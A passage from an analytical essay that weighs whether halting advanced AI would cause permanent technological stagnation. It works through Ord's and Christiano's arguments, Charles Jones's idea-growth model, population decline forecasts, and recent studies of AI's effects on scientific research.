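The last row also applies only if the stagnant civilisation survives for the same million years. If it lasted longer, the loss from stagnation would be smaller. The contented society that stays at today's technology for 500 million years would produce 500 million units, as much as the advancing civilisation in the example.

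The earlier comparison between building AI today and waiting fifty years left out the loss from the delay itself, which in this example is 0.01% of the future's value. The possibility that the pause never ends matters far more. If the chance of that is *q*, the expected loss is *q* × 499 million units, which exceeds the loss from a temporary fifty-year delay once *q* is above about one in 10,000. A pause that cuts extinction risk by one percentage point is worth having only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 1%.

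Someone who wants to show that a pause would be disastrous in the long run therefore needs evidence about *q*. Suppose an economist showed that each year without advanced AI costs trillions of dollars in lost output, or a doctor showed that it postpones cures for millions of patients. These findings would raise the estimated harm of arriving late, but they wouldn't help us estimate *q*, because they aren't evidence about whether later governments could lift a ban, whether researchers would keep the necessary skills, or whether people would still want AI after living without it for a century.

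The pace of research could also matter through its effect on the risk of extinction. If bringing progress forward by a year raised the chance of extinction by more than about two in a million, the added danger would outweigh the gain of 999 units. Lowering the chance by the same amount would double the benefit.

### Whether progress is better than standing still

Ord limits his result to the case for advancing progress. He writes that it does not directly undermine the argument that "progress is better than stasis", or the conclusion that we should protect progress if it is fragile. He adds that progress may be better than stasis even if humanity eventually causes its own end and progress brings that end sooner.

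In the example, moving the curve by a year changes the area under it very little, whatever happens to the end date, while replacing the curve with a flat line at today's level removes nearly all of that area. So someone can accept that advancing progress might do slight harm and still think stopping it would be a catastrophe.

Ord's result is consistent with the claim but does not prove it. Suppose that progress makes the average year ten times as valuable as a year at today's level, but leads after 1,000 years to a technology that kills everyone. A society that stopped at today's level and survived for another 100,000 years would produce ten times as much value in total. Progress is better than stasis only if it improves life by a larger factor than it shortens the future. How long a halted society would survive is a separate question.

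Ord also discusses a view that makes the two questions harder to separate. Some people think economies need steady growth of perhaps 3–5% a year to remain stable. If they are right, a slowdown could be the beginning of a collapse. Ord finds this plausible but notes that it supports a particular rate of growth, not faster growth in general. It might be good to speed up an economy growing at 2% a year and bad to speed up one growing at 5%. And if progress also brings humanity's end closer, the argument shows only that we have to accept a shorter future to avoid an earlier collapse.

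### If value eventually levels off

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts for a different reason that faster progress matters much in the very long run. He accepts that better technology improves people's lives and helps them develop still better technology, but he thinks this process must end long before humanity dies out. Growth of 1% a year would multiply output by about 10⁸⁶ in 20,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. At some point, he thinks, people will have discovered nearly everything useful, and value will level off.

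On Christiano's plateau, progress is complete and people live about as well as technology allows, which is the opposite of the stagnant plateau that Bostrom classed as an existential catastrophe. People a million years later will live equally well whether civilisation reaches this plateau in the year 3000 or 3100. Christiano imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The following century would be much better, but after that the same events would simply happen a hundred years sooner. He also thinks that people create most of the dangers that could permanently change the future, so faster progress brings forward both the dangers and the means of dealing with them.

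He still thinks faster AI development would be a huge benefit to people now alive. For the long run, he cares more about which technologies come first and whether people learn to foresee problems before they create them.

Ord replies that an advancement still has value even if there is a plateau. If people have settled billions of worlds by the time value levels off, one more year at that level is worth an enormous amount. In Ord's formula for a fixed end, the gain from an advancement depends on the height of the plateau but not on how long it lasts. The value of surviving does depend on how long it lasts, so a plateau strengthens the case for putting existential risk ahead of progress. But it gives no reason to think that progress does harm unless progress also brings the end forward. Ord is also unsure that humanity will reach a plateau, because it may not survive long enough.

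The disagreement is mostly about what to compare the gain with. If the civilisation in the example reached 1,000 units a year and stayed there for a billion years, advancing its progress by a year would still gain 999 units, but that would be about a billionth of the total. Christiano is right that the gain is a tiny share of the future, but it may still be enormous by today's standards, as Ord says.

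Neither view makes it safe to stop early, because a society that halts at 1 unit a year never reaches the plateau. Christiano assumed that society would reach it, and he acknowledged that the momentum of progress would matter more if there were a risk of indefinite stagnation ending in extinction. He saw little sign of that risk in history, since technology had advanced almost continuously for about a thousand years, with occasional setbacks but no apparent danger of stalling.

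## Would progress stop if only humans did the research?

Over the last two centuries, technology advanced while the number of researchers grew enormously. If each discovery takes more work than the one before, steady progress needs an ever larger research workforce. Past progress is then a poor guide to what would happen once that workforce stopped growing or shrank.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

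In most economic models of long-run growth, living standards rise because people have new ideas. A tractor can plough only one field at a time, but every factory in the world can use the same tractor design, so one good idea can make everybody richer. The growth rate is the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is how much the average researcher adds to growth.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured growth and the number of researchers for a range of industries, products and firms. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that higher salaries would not look like extra research. They then divided the growth rate by that number to get growth per researcher. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components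 on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The pace of doubling stayed roughly the same, so the average researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to it.

They found the same pattern in the American economy as a whole, where research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Research effort rose only about 22-fold over roughly the same period, so growth slowed to a little over half its earlier rate. According to the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in 2020 and also found a decline in research productivity.

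The philosopher William MacAskill extends the estimate back to 1800 in the end notes to *What We Owe The Future* (2022), and calculates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since then. The population that could contribute to research has grown about 15-fold, and the share of those people who do research has grown about 30-fold. Yet productivity in the leading economies grows no faster than it did in England in the early nineteenth century. The 30-fold increase would be very hard to repeat, because the United States already spends about 3% of its output on research by the official count, and 30 times that would be about 90%.

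In *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book, the forecaster Eli Lifland agrees that research has become harder but doubts that it has become 500 times harder. Official statistics miss much of the value of software and the internet, and discoveries can take years to affect them. New fields can also open up easy discoveries, as deep learning did. Lifland finds it plausible that the true rate of productivity growth has risen between 5-fold and 50-fold since 1800. If so, research has become only 10 to 100 times harder.

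MacAskill answers part of this in his end notes. Economists who tried to correct the statistics for free online services found that counting them explained only a small part of the recent slowdown. Older statistics probably missed even more, such as the value of the telephone, electric light and running water. This is a good reply to the complaint about the internet, but it does not rule out a long delay between discoveries and their economic effects.

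Progress need not stop even if Bloom and colleagues are right. *Draft for comment: Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay on their paper, contrasts the economist Robert Gordon's prediction of the "end of growth" with fellow economist Tyler Cowen's view that the slowdown is temporary. Growth continued throughout the period Bloom and colleagues studied because research effort rose fast enough to offset most of the growing difficulty of finding ideas. We need a model to find out what happens when effort stops rising.

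### A model of research with and without population growth

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, sets out a simple model in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Let *A* be the level of technology and *N* the number of people, all of whom sometimes have new ideas as they work. In its simplest form, the model is:

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *N* ÷ *A*ᵝ

Here *α* is a constant and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is zero, they never get harder, and a constant population produces the same percentage growth for ever. The data from Bloom and colleagues imply a *β* of about 3 for the whole economy. At that value, each time technology doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes eight times as many researchers (2³). Technology can grow 1% a year indefinitely only if the number of researchers grows about 3% a year.

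If technology grows by 1% a year today and *β* is 3, the growth rate is 0.01 × *n* ÷ *A*³, where *n* is the number of researchers and *A* is the level of technology, both as multiples of today's. Multiplying the growth rate by *A* gives the yearly increase in technology, 0.01 × *n* ÷ *A*².

By the rules of calculus, *A*³ increases 3*A*² times as fast as *A*. The *A*² terms cancel, so *A*³ increases by 0.03 × *n* each year. Adding up all the years gives:

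*A*³ = 1 + 0.03 × *E*

*E* is the total amount of research that people do from now on, measured in years of research at today's level. If the number of researchers stays constant, *E* is the number of years that have passed. After 1,000 years, *A*³ is 31 and technology is about 3.1 times today's level. After a million years, *A*³ is 30,001 and technology is about 31 times today's level. Technology never stops improving, but the first doubling takes about 230 years, the second 1,900 and the third 15,000.

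If the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year, the first year supplies about one year's worth of today's research, the next 0.99, the next 0.98, and so on. Even continued for ever, this would add up to only 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100 years' worth. *A*³ could therefore never exceed 1 + 0.03 × 100, which is 4, so technology could never exceed the cube root of 4, or about 1.6 times today's level. People would achieve half of this improvement within about fifty years.

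The table gives the level of technology as a multiple of today's for these two cases and two others:

| Number of researchers | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.6 | 3.1 | 31 |
| Shrinks by 0.5% a year | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Shrinks by 1% a year to a tenth of today's number, then stays constant | 1.4 | 1.8 | 14 |

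Only the two cases of endless decline are stagnation in the strict sense, because only they have a ceiling on technology. In the last row, the number of researchers eventually falls far below today's, but technology still improves without limit. Jones draws the same distinction between a small population and one that keeps shrinking.

With a constant number of researchers, progress is extremely slow. South Korea's income per person rose about 29-fold between 1953 and 2018, largely because South Koreans could adopt technology that already existed elsewhere. A world with a constant number of researchers would take more than half a million years to make a similar gain, because it would have to invent everything itself. Like the slowly growing society described earlier, it escapes permanent stagnation only if it lasts long enough to reach technological maturity, and we cannot work out from the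 model how far away maturity is.

### How much depends on the numbers

MacAskill thinks a *β* of 3 may be too high, because Bloom and colleagues used a narrow measure of productivity that leaves out some of the growth technology makes possible. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner repeated the calculation for him using income per person. American income per person grew 3.7-fold between 1950 and 2014, while research effort grew about 12-fold, which implies a *β* of roughly 2. Each doubling then takes four times as much research as the one before. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised MacAskill's chapter, gives an example in which the first doubling takes 10 years and the next three, with the same effort each year, take 40, 160 and 640 years.

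The choice of *β* makes a huge difference if the number of researchers stays constant. After a million years, technology reaches 31 times today's level if *β* is 3, 141 times if it is 2, and about 10,000 times if it is 1. But if the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, technology levels off at 1.6, 1.7 and 2 times today's level for the same values of *β*. Even if ideas never get harder to find, it levels off at only 2.7 times. Lifland's doubts about the statistics are therefore a good reason for optimism if the population is stable, but only a weak one if it keeps shrinking.

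A larger share of people could also become researchers. If that share rose tenfold and stayed there, *E* would grow ten times as fast. With a constant population, technology would then reach 6.7 times today's level after 1,000 years, instead of 3.1 times. With a population that shrank by 1% a year, the ceiling on technology would rise from 1.6 to 3.1 times today's level. Better universities or research funding would have a similar effect if they made each researcher permanently more productive. Such reforms would be very valuable, but technology would still have a ceiling if the population kept shrinking.

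Jones considers whether a shrinking population might get richer another way, by sharing the same machines and buildings among fewer people. This would work only if the population shrank faster than the machines and buildings wore out. Populations shrink by perhaps 1% a year at most, while these lose at least 3–5% of their value each year, so Jones finds it implausible as a source of lasting growth.

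His model may even be too optimistic, because it assumes that people never forget what they have learned. If knowledge decayed at a steady rate while the population shrank, living standards would eventually fall. MacAskill's end notes give the example of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. The islanders gradually stopped making bone tools, and they stopped eating fish, which they had once relied on heavily. Books and computers make such losses less likely today, but people still have to understand what is stored in them.

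### Whether the population will shrink

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that the world's population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% in the UN's estimate a decade earlier. Our World in Data was still using the 2024 projections in August 2026. According to IISD's summary of them, *Global population to peak this century*, the population will probably peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. In more than half of all countries the average is below 2.1, roughly the number needed to keep a population steady without immigration.

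A fall from 10.3 to 10.2 billion is far slower than the 1% a year in the example. But the Associated Press reports that the UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, which averages about 1% a year. The whole world would shrink at a similar rate if women everywhere had about 1.5 children. Each generation would be about 29% smaller than the last, which is a fall of about 1.1% a year if generations are thirty years apart.

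MacAskill preferred a 2020 projection from the University of Washington, in which the population peaks soon after mid-century and declines substantially by 2100. The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso look further ahead in their 2025 book *After the Spike*, arguing that if birth rates stay below replacement, the population will keep falling each generation rather than level off. They would like the population to stabilise, and think continued decline would be a serious loss, partly because people benefit from each other's discoveries.

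The number of researchers could keep rising for some time after the population peaks. By MacAskill's rough count, 3.6 billion people, fewer than half of those alive, live in countries rich enough for them to contribute to frontier research. As poorer countries grow richer, many more of their citizens could become scientists and engineers, so technology may not reach a ceiling until long after world population starts to fall.

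In Jones's model, a government could prevent the decline by subsidising larger families. Parents in the model have fewer children than would be best for society because they do not take into account that their children's ideas will benefit everyone else. If the government acts early enough, population and living standards both grow for ever.

If a society waits too long to adopt it, even the best policy ends in decline. Knowledge keeps accumulating while the population falls, so the ideas one more child might contribute become less valuable compared with what people already know. With the numbers Jones chose, the turning point comes when technological growth falls below 0.1% a year. In the earlier example of a 1% annual decline, growth would fall that low after about 120 years.

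This result shows only that increasing the population would no longer be worthwhile by the model's standard of welfare. People would still be able to increase their numbers, and those who wanted large families for religious or personal reasons could still have them. Jones says his results are not a forecast, and he names AI, the end of ageing and the spread of high-fertility groups as possible ways out.

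### The dispute over the odds

In 2022, MacAskill thought there was a 35% chance that economic growth would slow this century and tend towards stagnation. He gave 30% to faster growth, perhaps driven by AI, 25% to growth at about the same rate as before, and 10% to a catastrophe that killed billions. He warned that these numbers were extremely uncertain and that he would probably disagree with several of them by the time his book came out.

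Lifland put the chance of stagnation this century at 5%. He and four other members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, also gave a combined estimate of 5%, with individual estimates ranging from 1% to 10%.

Much of the disagreement was about AI. Lifland gave transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 if no catastrophe came first, and he inferred from MacAskill's numbers that MacAskill gave it about 33%. That leaves a 20% chance of no transformative AI by 2100 for Lifland and about 67% for MacAskill. If stagnation can happen only without transformative AI, their overall stagnation estimates of 5% and 35% imply that its probability in that case is 25% for Lifland and about 52% for MacAskill.

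The relevant figures for the claim that progress would stop without AI are 25% and 52%. They differ by a factor of two instead of seven, and even Lifland's 25% is high enough to take seriously. But both men estimated the chance that growth would slow this century, not that it would end for good. In the example with a constant number of researchers, growth falls from 1% to 0.25% a year within a century. That could count as stagnation in MacAskill's sense, even though technology never stops improving.

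Their estimates predate the release of ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. In the same book, MacAskill wrote that he did not know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, and he gave the risk of stagnation as one reason it might be good. Lifland thought speeding up AI would be bad because of the danger from AI itself.

MacAskill now expects much more from AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper with Fin Moorhouse, he argues that AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The paper is mainly about how institutions could cope with so many changes at once. This concern is nearly the opposite of his earlier one, but it does not make a world without AI any less likely to stagnate.

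### How long stagnation would last

MacAskill argued in 2022 that stagnation might last a very long time. If it had a 90% chance of lasting two centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years, its expected length would be 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,180 years. The ten-thousand-year case contributes 1,000 of those years, so the expected length depends almost entirely on how probable that case is. Lifland put the chance of stagnation lasting ten thousand years or more at less than 2%, and the expected length at 600 years.

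Both men agreed that one society could be enough to restart progress. MacAskill, as quoted in Lifland's review, accepted that with many different and changing societies, one would probably manage it. But he gave several reasons why it might take centuries or millennia.

One reason progress could stop is that the world increasingly shares a single culture. If that culture turned against science, there might be no independent society left to do things differently, especially under a world government. Earlier periods of stagnation were regional. Scientific progress in the Islamic world slowed markedly at some point between 1200 and 1400, but it later sped up in Europe. According to MacAskill's end notes, Ottoman presses printed about 50,000 books in the eighteenth century, while European presses printed about a billion.

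Lifland replied that the world is still quite diverse, and that a global culture would have to stay uniform for thousands of years. He gave this less than a 5% chance. He also thought that a stagnant world would lack the advanced technology that might allow it to enforce uniformity. MacAskill partly agreed, writing in an end note that without advanced AI to fix values in place, culture would keep changing over many thousands of years until some society restarted growth.

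MacAskill's next reason is that a smaller population would make recovery harder, and the model supports this. Suppose technology has reached 1.5 times today's level and one society, with a hundredth of today's researchers, returns to serious research. Its technology would grow by 0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 1.5³, or about 0.003% a year. The society could restart rapid growth only if it became much larger or persuaded others to join in. If billions of people had merely lost interest in science, many might copy a successful neighbour, but without those billions the society's population would first have to grow for centuries. MacAskill notes that population growth would bring no economic reward for hundreds of years, so people would need some other reason to want large families.

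He also suggested that repeated catastrophes might interrupt every recovery. Lifland found this the most plausible way for stagnation to last, but he thought it was mainly a reason to prevent catastrophes and prepare refuges for survivors rather than to speed up technology in general.

Both estimates of the expected length are far short of a permanent halt. In the earlier example of a civilisation lasting a million years, a delay of 1,180 years reduces the future's value by about 0.24% if an outside event fixes the end date, while staying at today's level for ever reduces it by 99.8%. MacAskill worried about long stagnation mainly because humanity might not survive it.

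### Whether high-fertility groups would reverse the decline

Some groups have many more children than the people around them. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have averaged more than seven children in recent decades. If children raised in such groups tend to have large families too, these groups will eventually outnumber everyone else, and the total population will start to rise again. Lifland argues against MacAskill on these grounds, writing that a few cultures will dominate over time as long as they keep their birth rates high.

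The argument works only if enough children keep their parents' way of life. Suppose women in a group average six children, and half of them stay in the group and have equally large families. Each woman then has three children who carry on the tradition. Replacing a generation takes about 2.1 children per woman, so the group grows by about 43% every generation. A group of one million would pass eight billion in about 25 generations, or 750 years. But if women averaged four children and half still left, only two would carry on the tradition and the group would slowly shrink.

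Samuel Arenberg, Spears, Geruso and colleagues argue in a 2021 research note that children inherit their parents' family size too imperfectly to guarantee a recovery, and that birth rates are falling even in many high-fertility groups. MacAskill points out that modern secular culture has already made some high-fertility religious groups more like their neighbours.

The critics show that a recovery is not inevitable, but one lasting exception to the decline would be enough to bring it about. The longer the decline continues, the more chances one has to appear. But a group that protects its traditions by avoiding modern culture might not want to restart modern science.

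If no exception ever appeared, the population would keep falling until humanity went extinct. A population of 10.3 billion that shrank by 1% a year would be down to its last person in about 2,300 years, so it could not become the stagnant civilisation lasting 100,000 years described in the October 2025 argument. For humanity to survive for ages without advancing, its numbers would have to stop falling, and something other than a shortage of people would have to prevent even slow research from accumulating.

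## Is advanced AI the only way to keep progress going?

AI could replace the researchers that a shrinking population no longer supplies. But the argument that we need transformative AI to avoid a permanently stunted civilisation assumes that progress would otherwise stop short of technological maturity. Its defenders therefore have to show that nothing else could get us there, not just that AI would get us there sooner.

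### Researchers that people can copy

Raising and educating a human researcher takes about twenty-five years, and the size of the population limits how many there can be. If AI could do research, a company would need only more chips and electricity to run another copy, so research effort would depend on the size of the economy instead.

Better technology would also make more copies affordable. Suppose AI does all the research in the idea-growth model with a *β* of 3. If each doubling of technology lets the economy run eight times as many AI researchers, the extra researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and technology keeps growing by 1% a year until it nears physical limits. If each doubling brings more than eight times as many, growth accelerates. If it brings only four times as many, growth slows, but technology still reaches 11 times today's level after 1,000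 years and about 10,000 times after a million. With a constant number of human researchers, technology would reach 3.1 times today's level after 1,000 years and 31 times after a million.

### What bottlenecks do to the gain

AI may be unable to do all the research. Suppose a new medicine takes ten years to develop, with five years spent on reading, reasoning and design, and five on laboratory experiments and clinical trials. An AI that did the thinking instantly would cut the total to five years, but an even cleverer AI would not cut it further, because the experiments and trials would still take as long as before.

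Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a general version of this example. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones.) In his model, the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how badly a shortage of one task holds up the others. If every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, his formula reduces to:

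speed-up = 1 ÷ (*g* ÷ *c* + 1 − *g*)

Here *g* is the share of tasks that AI does, and *c* is how many times more cheaply it does them than people would. In the table's last column, tasks need not be done in fixed proportions, so researchers can partly make up for a scarce task by doing more of the plentiful ones.

| Share of tasks AI does | AI ten times cheaper | AI costs nothing | AI costs nothing, milder bottlenecks |
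|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 10,000 |

When AI does half the tasks, making it free instead of ten times cheaper barely helps. Extending it to more tasks helps enormously.

Computers can do more of the research in some fields than in others. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that mathematics, computer science and parts of biology and materials science could advance very quickly, because researchers can work from reasoning, simulations and existing data. But an ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan would take seventy years, and new drugs would still have to pass through human trials and regulators. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, similarly notes that AI can test software thousands of times on a computer, while drugs and chips require physical tests. Choosing what to study may be another bottleneck. Charles Jones (2026),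 in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that computers calculate very quickly but people still decide which hypothesis to test.

Whether a bottleneck could permanently halt progress depends on what it consists of. If it consists only of waiting, it slows progress without stopping it. A seventy-year trial is a serious obstacle to achieving a century of progress in a decade, but in 100,000 years a society could run more than 1,400 such trials one after another.

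Tasks that only people can do are a greater problem if the number of people keeps falling. Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks at no cost, so that each remaining researcher achieves ten times as much. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, technology can reach at most 3.1 times today's level, compared with 1.6 times without AI's help. If AI does 99% of the tasks, the limit is 6.7 times. The limit would disappear only if machines took over the remaining human tasks or the population stopped shrinking.

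Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much such "weak links" might slow the whole American economy. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation follows its historical pattern. If every industry instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last human tasks. These figures are preliminary and rest partly on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated each year, a measurement Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to this disagreement about bottlenecks.

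### What AI has done for research so far

AI has improved quickly at writing software. Oettl cites an estimate from METR, which tests AI systems, that their capability doubles about every four months, and attributes this speed to the lack of physical tests in software. Gains across science as a whole are less even. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat AI as a tool that helps scientists search among possible combinations of ideas, not as a full replacement for them. They expect it to help more in biology, where data are plentiful, than in physics, where researchers have few unexplained observations to work from.

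Software and mathematics suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check much of the work and no physical experiments are needed. AI's success in these fields is strong evidence of what it can do in research that consists of reasoning, but much weaker evidence of how quickly it could deliver a cure or a new material. It also does not show that AI was necessary, since people might have reached the same results later.

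The best evidence from laboratory science concerns an older and much narrower system, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic code. Finding one shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that laboratories kept finding shapes by experiment at almost the same rate, often using the predictions as a starting point.

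Hill and Stein then compared proteins whose structure experimenters had already solved with proteins whose structure AlphaFold revealed for the first time. Basic research on the newly revealed proteins rose by 15–40% relative to the others. Early drug research on them did not rise noticeably in the first three years, although the data are noisy and companies often keep such work private. Hill and Stein suggest that scientists need more basic research before they can use these proteins as drug targets.

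Measures of scientists' productivity are harder to interpret. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* describes a study in which grant proposals with heavy AI use led to about 5% more publications at the US National Institutes of Health. Few of the extra papers became highly cited, and the pattern did not appear at the National Science Foundation. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million papers and found that most trends in scientific writing continued largely unchanged through 2025. Both studies use data from before the strongest current models existed, so they show how slowly earlier tools changed research but not what the newest ones can do.

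### Whether AI narrows research

Copies of one AI may all have the same ideas. A million of them would then contribute much less than a million people, and scientific research might concentrate on a few popular topics.

The largest study of this danger is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026). They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified about 311,000 among 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how widely batches of papers spread. AI papers spread 4.63% less widely than other papers. Studies that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another.

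Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not, so they had good reason to keep using it even if science as a whole became narrower. Hao and colleagues think this narrowing happens mainly because AI works best on topics with plentiful data, so its users gather there.

Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, rather than comparing science before and after AI. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding a narrow group of papers to a field does not make the field narrower unless scientists abandon other topics to write them. Most of the data also come from before general-purpose language models, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) likewise found that AI-based research covered less diverse topics, and that it had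 more citations and retractions.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI systems sets of five related papers from 155 research areas and told them to propose something novel. The 219,655 resulting ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same areas, and they stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work did. They anticipated 28.5% of the following year's leading topics, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same work.

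Using several different models recovered only about a third of the missing breadth, so a varied group of AI researchers may be less varied than it looks. Four of the five models were fairly small, but size may not explain the narrowness, since GPT-5.4, the most powerful, produced the most tightly clustered ideas. AI's ideas were narrower in every field studied except mathematics.

Other recent studies find little narrowing, or the opposite. In Bekkerman and colleagues' data, the range of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022. Computer science had been narrowing since long before then. The sharp apparent narrowing in health and life sciences was largely due to journals starting to require the same standard passages about licences and authors' roles.

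Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022 and well above the earlier trend. Scientists whose writing showed the strongest signs of AI explored new fields the most, but this was already true before language models became common, so AI may not be the cause.

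AlphaFold2 offers a clearer case of AI widening research. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) examined 245,396 protein structures from a public database. The share that were unlike anything studied before had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold2's release, mainly among papers that cited it and proteins for which its predictions were reliable.

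Sun and colleagues propose that a tool narrows research if it improves the odds of success most where data are already plentiful, and widens it if it helps most with unfamiliar problems, which could reconcile these findings. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which weaker AI encourages safe, incremental projects and only very capable AI encourages novel ones.

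The measured narrowing in the range of research topics is a few per cent, and at least one important tool widened the range. A narrowing of a few per cent is far too little to cancel the gain from multiplying research effort many times over. It might matter more if AI did nearly all the research, because few human scientists would be left to pursue the topics it neglected.

### Making people smarter

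In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Lifland writes that human cloning and genetic enhancement are already feasible or nearly so, and that countries avoid them mainly because of taboos. He expects some countries would try them if stagnation began to look likely, since success might make a country a world power. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares favour work on enhancing human intelligence.

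A one-time increase in people's research productivity would not be enough if the population kept shrinking. Like AI that does most research tasks, it would raise the ceiling on technology without removing it. If the population fell by 1% a year, each thirty-year generation would have to be about 35% more productive than the last to keep total research effort steady. Nobody knows whether biology allows such gains for ten generations, let alone a hundred. Cloning could slow the population decline, but only if people were willing to raise the children.

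If the population were stable, enhancement would only have to speed progress up, not keep it from stalling. That makes it a real alternative to AI, but an unproven one, and a society that renounced AI might renounce enhancement for the same reasons. Enhancement might also be a slower route to AI. People who want humanity to build superhuman minds eventually could hope that enhanced researchers would do it safely, and a delay of a century or two would matter little in the long run.

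### Recruiting more of the world's people

If everyone had the opportunities of the 3.6 billion people who live in countries rich enough to contribute to frontier research, the world would have about 2.3 times as many researchers. This would require good schools, universities and research jobs in countries that now have few of them, but no new technology.

With a stable population, technology would then reach 4.1 times today's level after 1,000 years, instead of 3.1 times. With a population shrinking by 1% a year, the ceiling would rise from 1.6 to about 2 times today's level. This gain can happen only once, because after everyone has the opportunity to do research, there is nobody left to recruit. Giving everyone that opportunity could postpone stagnation for decades and would be worth doing anyway, but it does not refute the claim that AI is necessary.

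Existing AI may already be helping to keep progress going. Zheng and colleagues found that after 2022, scientists in poorer, non-English-speaking countries moved into new subjects more than other scientists did, although Chinese researchers probably account for most of the change. Language models can make it easier to read and write in English, which would let more people take part in research without replacing anyone.

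### Narrow tools and the AI that already exists

A society might ban general AI but keep building systems like AlphaFold2, each for a particular task. Past automation gives some reason to think this could work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their subsequent growth in productivity, meaning the output they get from a given amount of labour and capital. Nearly all of that automation used ordinary machines and software, without any general AI.

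However, narrow tools have to keep taking over new tasks. If people still do 10% of research tasks and the number of people doing them falls by 1% a year, their share of tasks must also fall by about 1% a year to keep research going at the same pace. After a century, it would be roughly 3.7%. Each tool may also need expensive data. Experimenters have solved about 130,000 distinct protein structures since the 1970s, and at $100,000 each, a collection that size would cost about $13 billion.

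If narrow tools kept spreading, together they would eventually do most of the research. A collection of systems that does most scientific and economic work is transformative AI by the definition used here, even if no single system is general. Progress sustained this way would therefore not need a single general system, but it would still rely on transformative AI unless the population stabilises and people keep doing a substantial share of the work.

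Today's AI is far more general than AlphaFold2. If governments froze it at its December 2026 level but let everyone keep using it, whatever research the existing models can do without human help would no longer depend on the size of the population, because people could keep copying the models. In laboratory science, frozen AI would make each researcher more productive, but people would still have to do whatever the AI and other machines could not. If the population kept falling, there would still be a ceiling on progress. Nobody can calculate how high it would be, because nobody has measured what share of all research tasks existing AI can do.

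Much of the benefit of today's AI has probably not arrived yet. Sun and colleagues found that in 2024, three years after AlphaFold2's release, only 20.5% of new protein structures came from papers that cited it. Scientists might spend decades learning to use the models of 2026, and engineers might use them to design better robots for laboratories. If that were eventually enough to automate the remaining tasks, a ban on more advanced AI would not cause permanent stagnation. People who are most impressed by recent AI therefore have less reason to think that stopping here would be a catastrophe.

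### Taking thousands of years longer

The last alternative is to continue with human researchers and accept slow progress. This requires a stable population of any size and institutions that keep teaching and doing science. In the idea-growth model, even a tenth of today's researchers could then keep improving technology without limit.

This refutes the claim that progress must stop without AI. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that humanity would never reach technological maturity, because nobody knows how far away maturity is. At a *β* of 3, a constant number of researchers could reach it in about 270,000 years if it requires technology 20 times as advanced as today's, but would need about 33 billion years if it requires technology 1,000 times as advanced, far longer than the Earth will remain habitable.

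The shorter journey would still take almost as long as our species has existed. For most of that time, people would have to protect themselves from pandemics, wars and asteroids with technology not much better than what they started with.

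## Is a civilisation that stops advancing safe?

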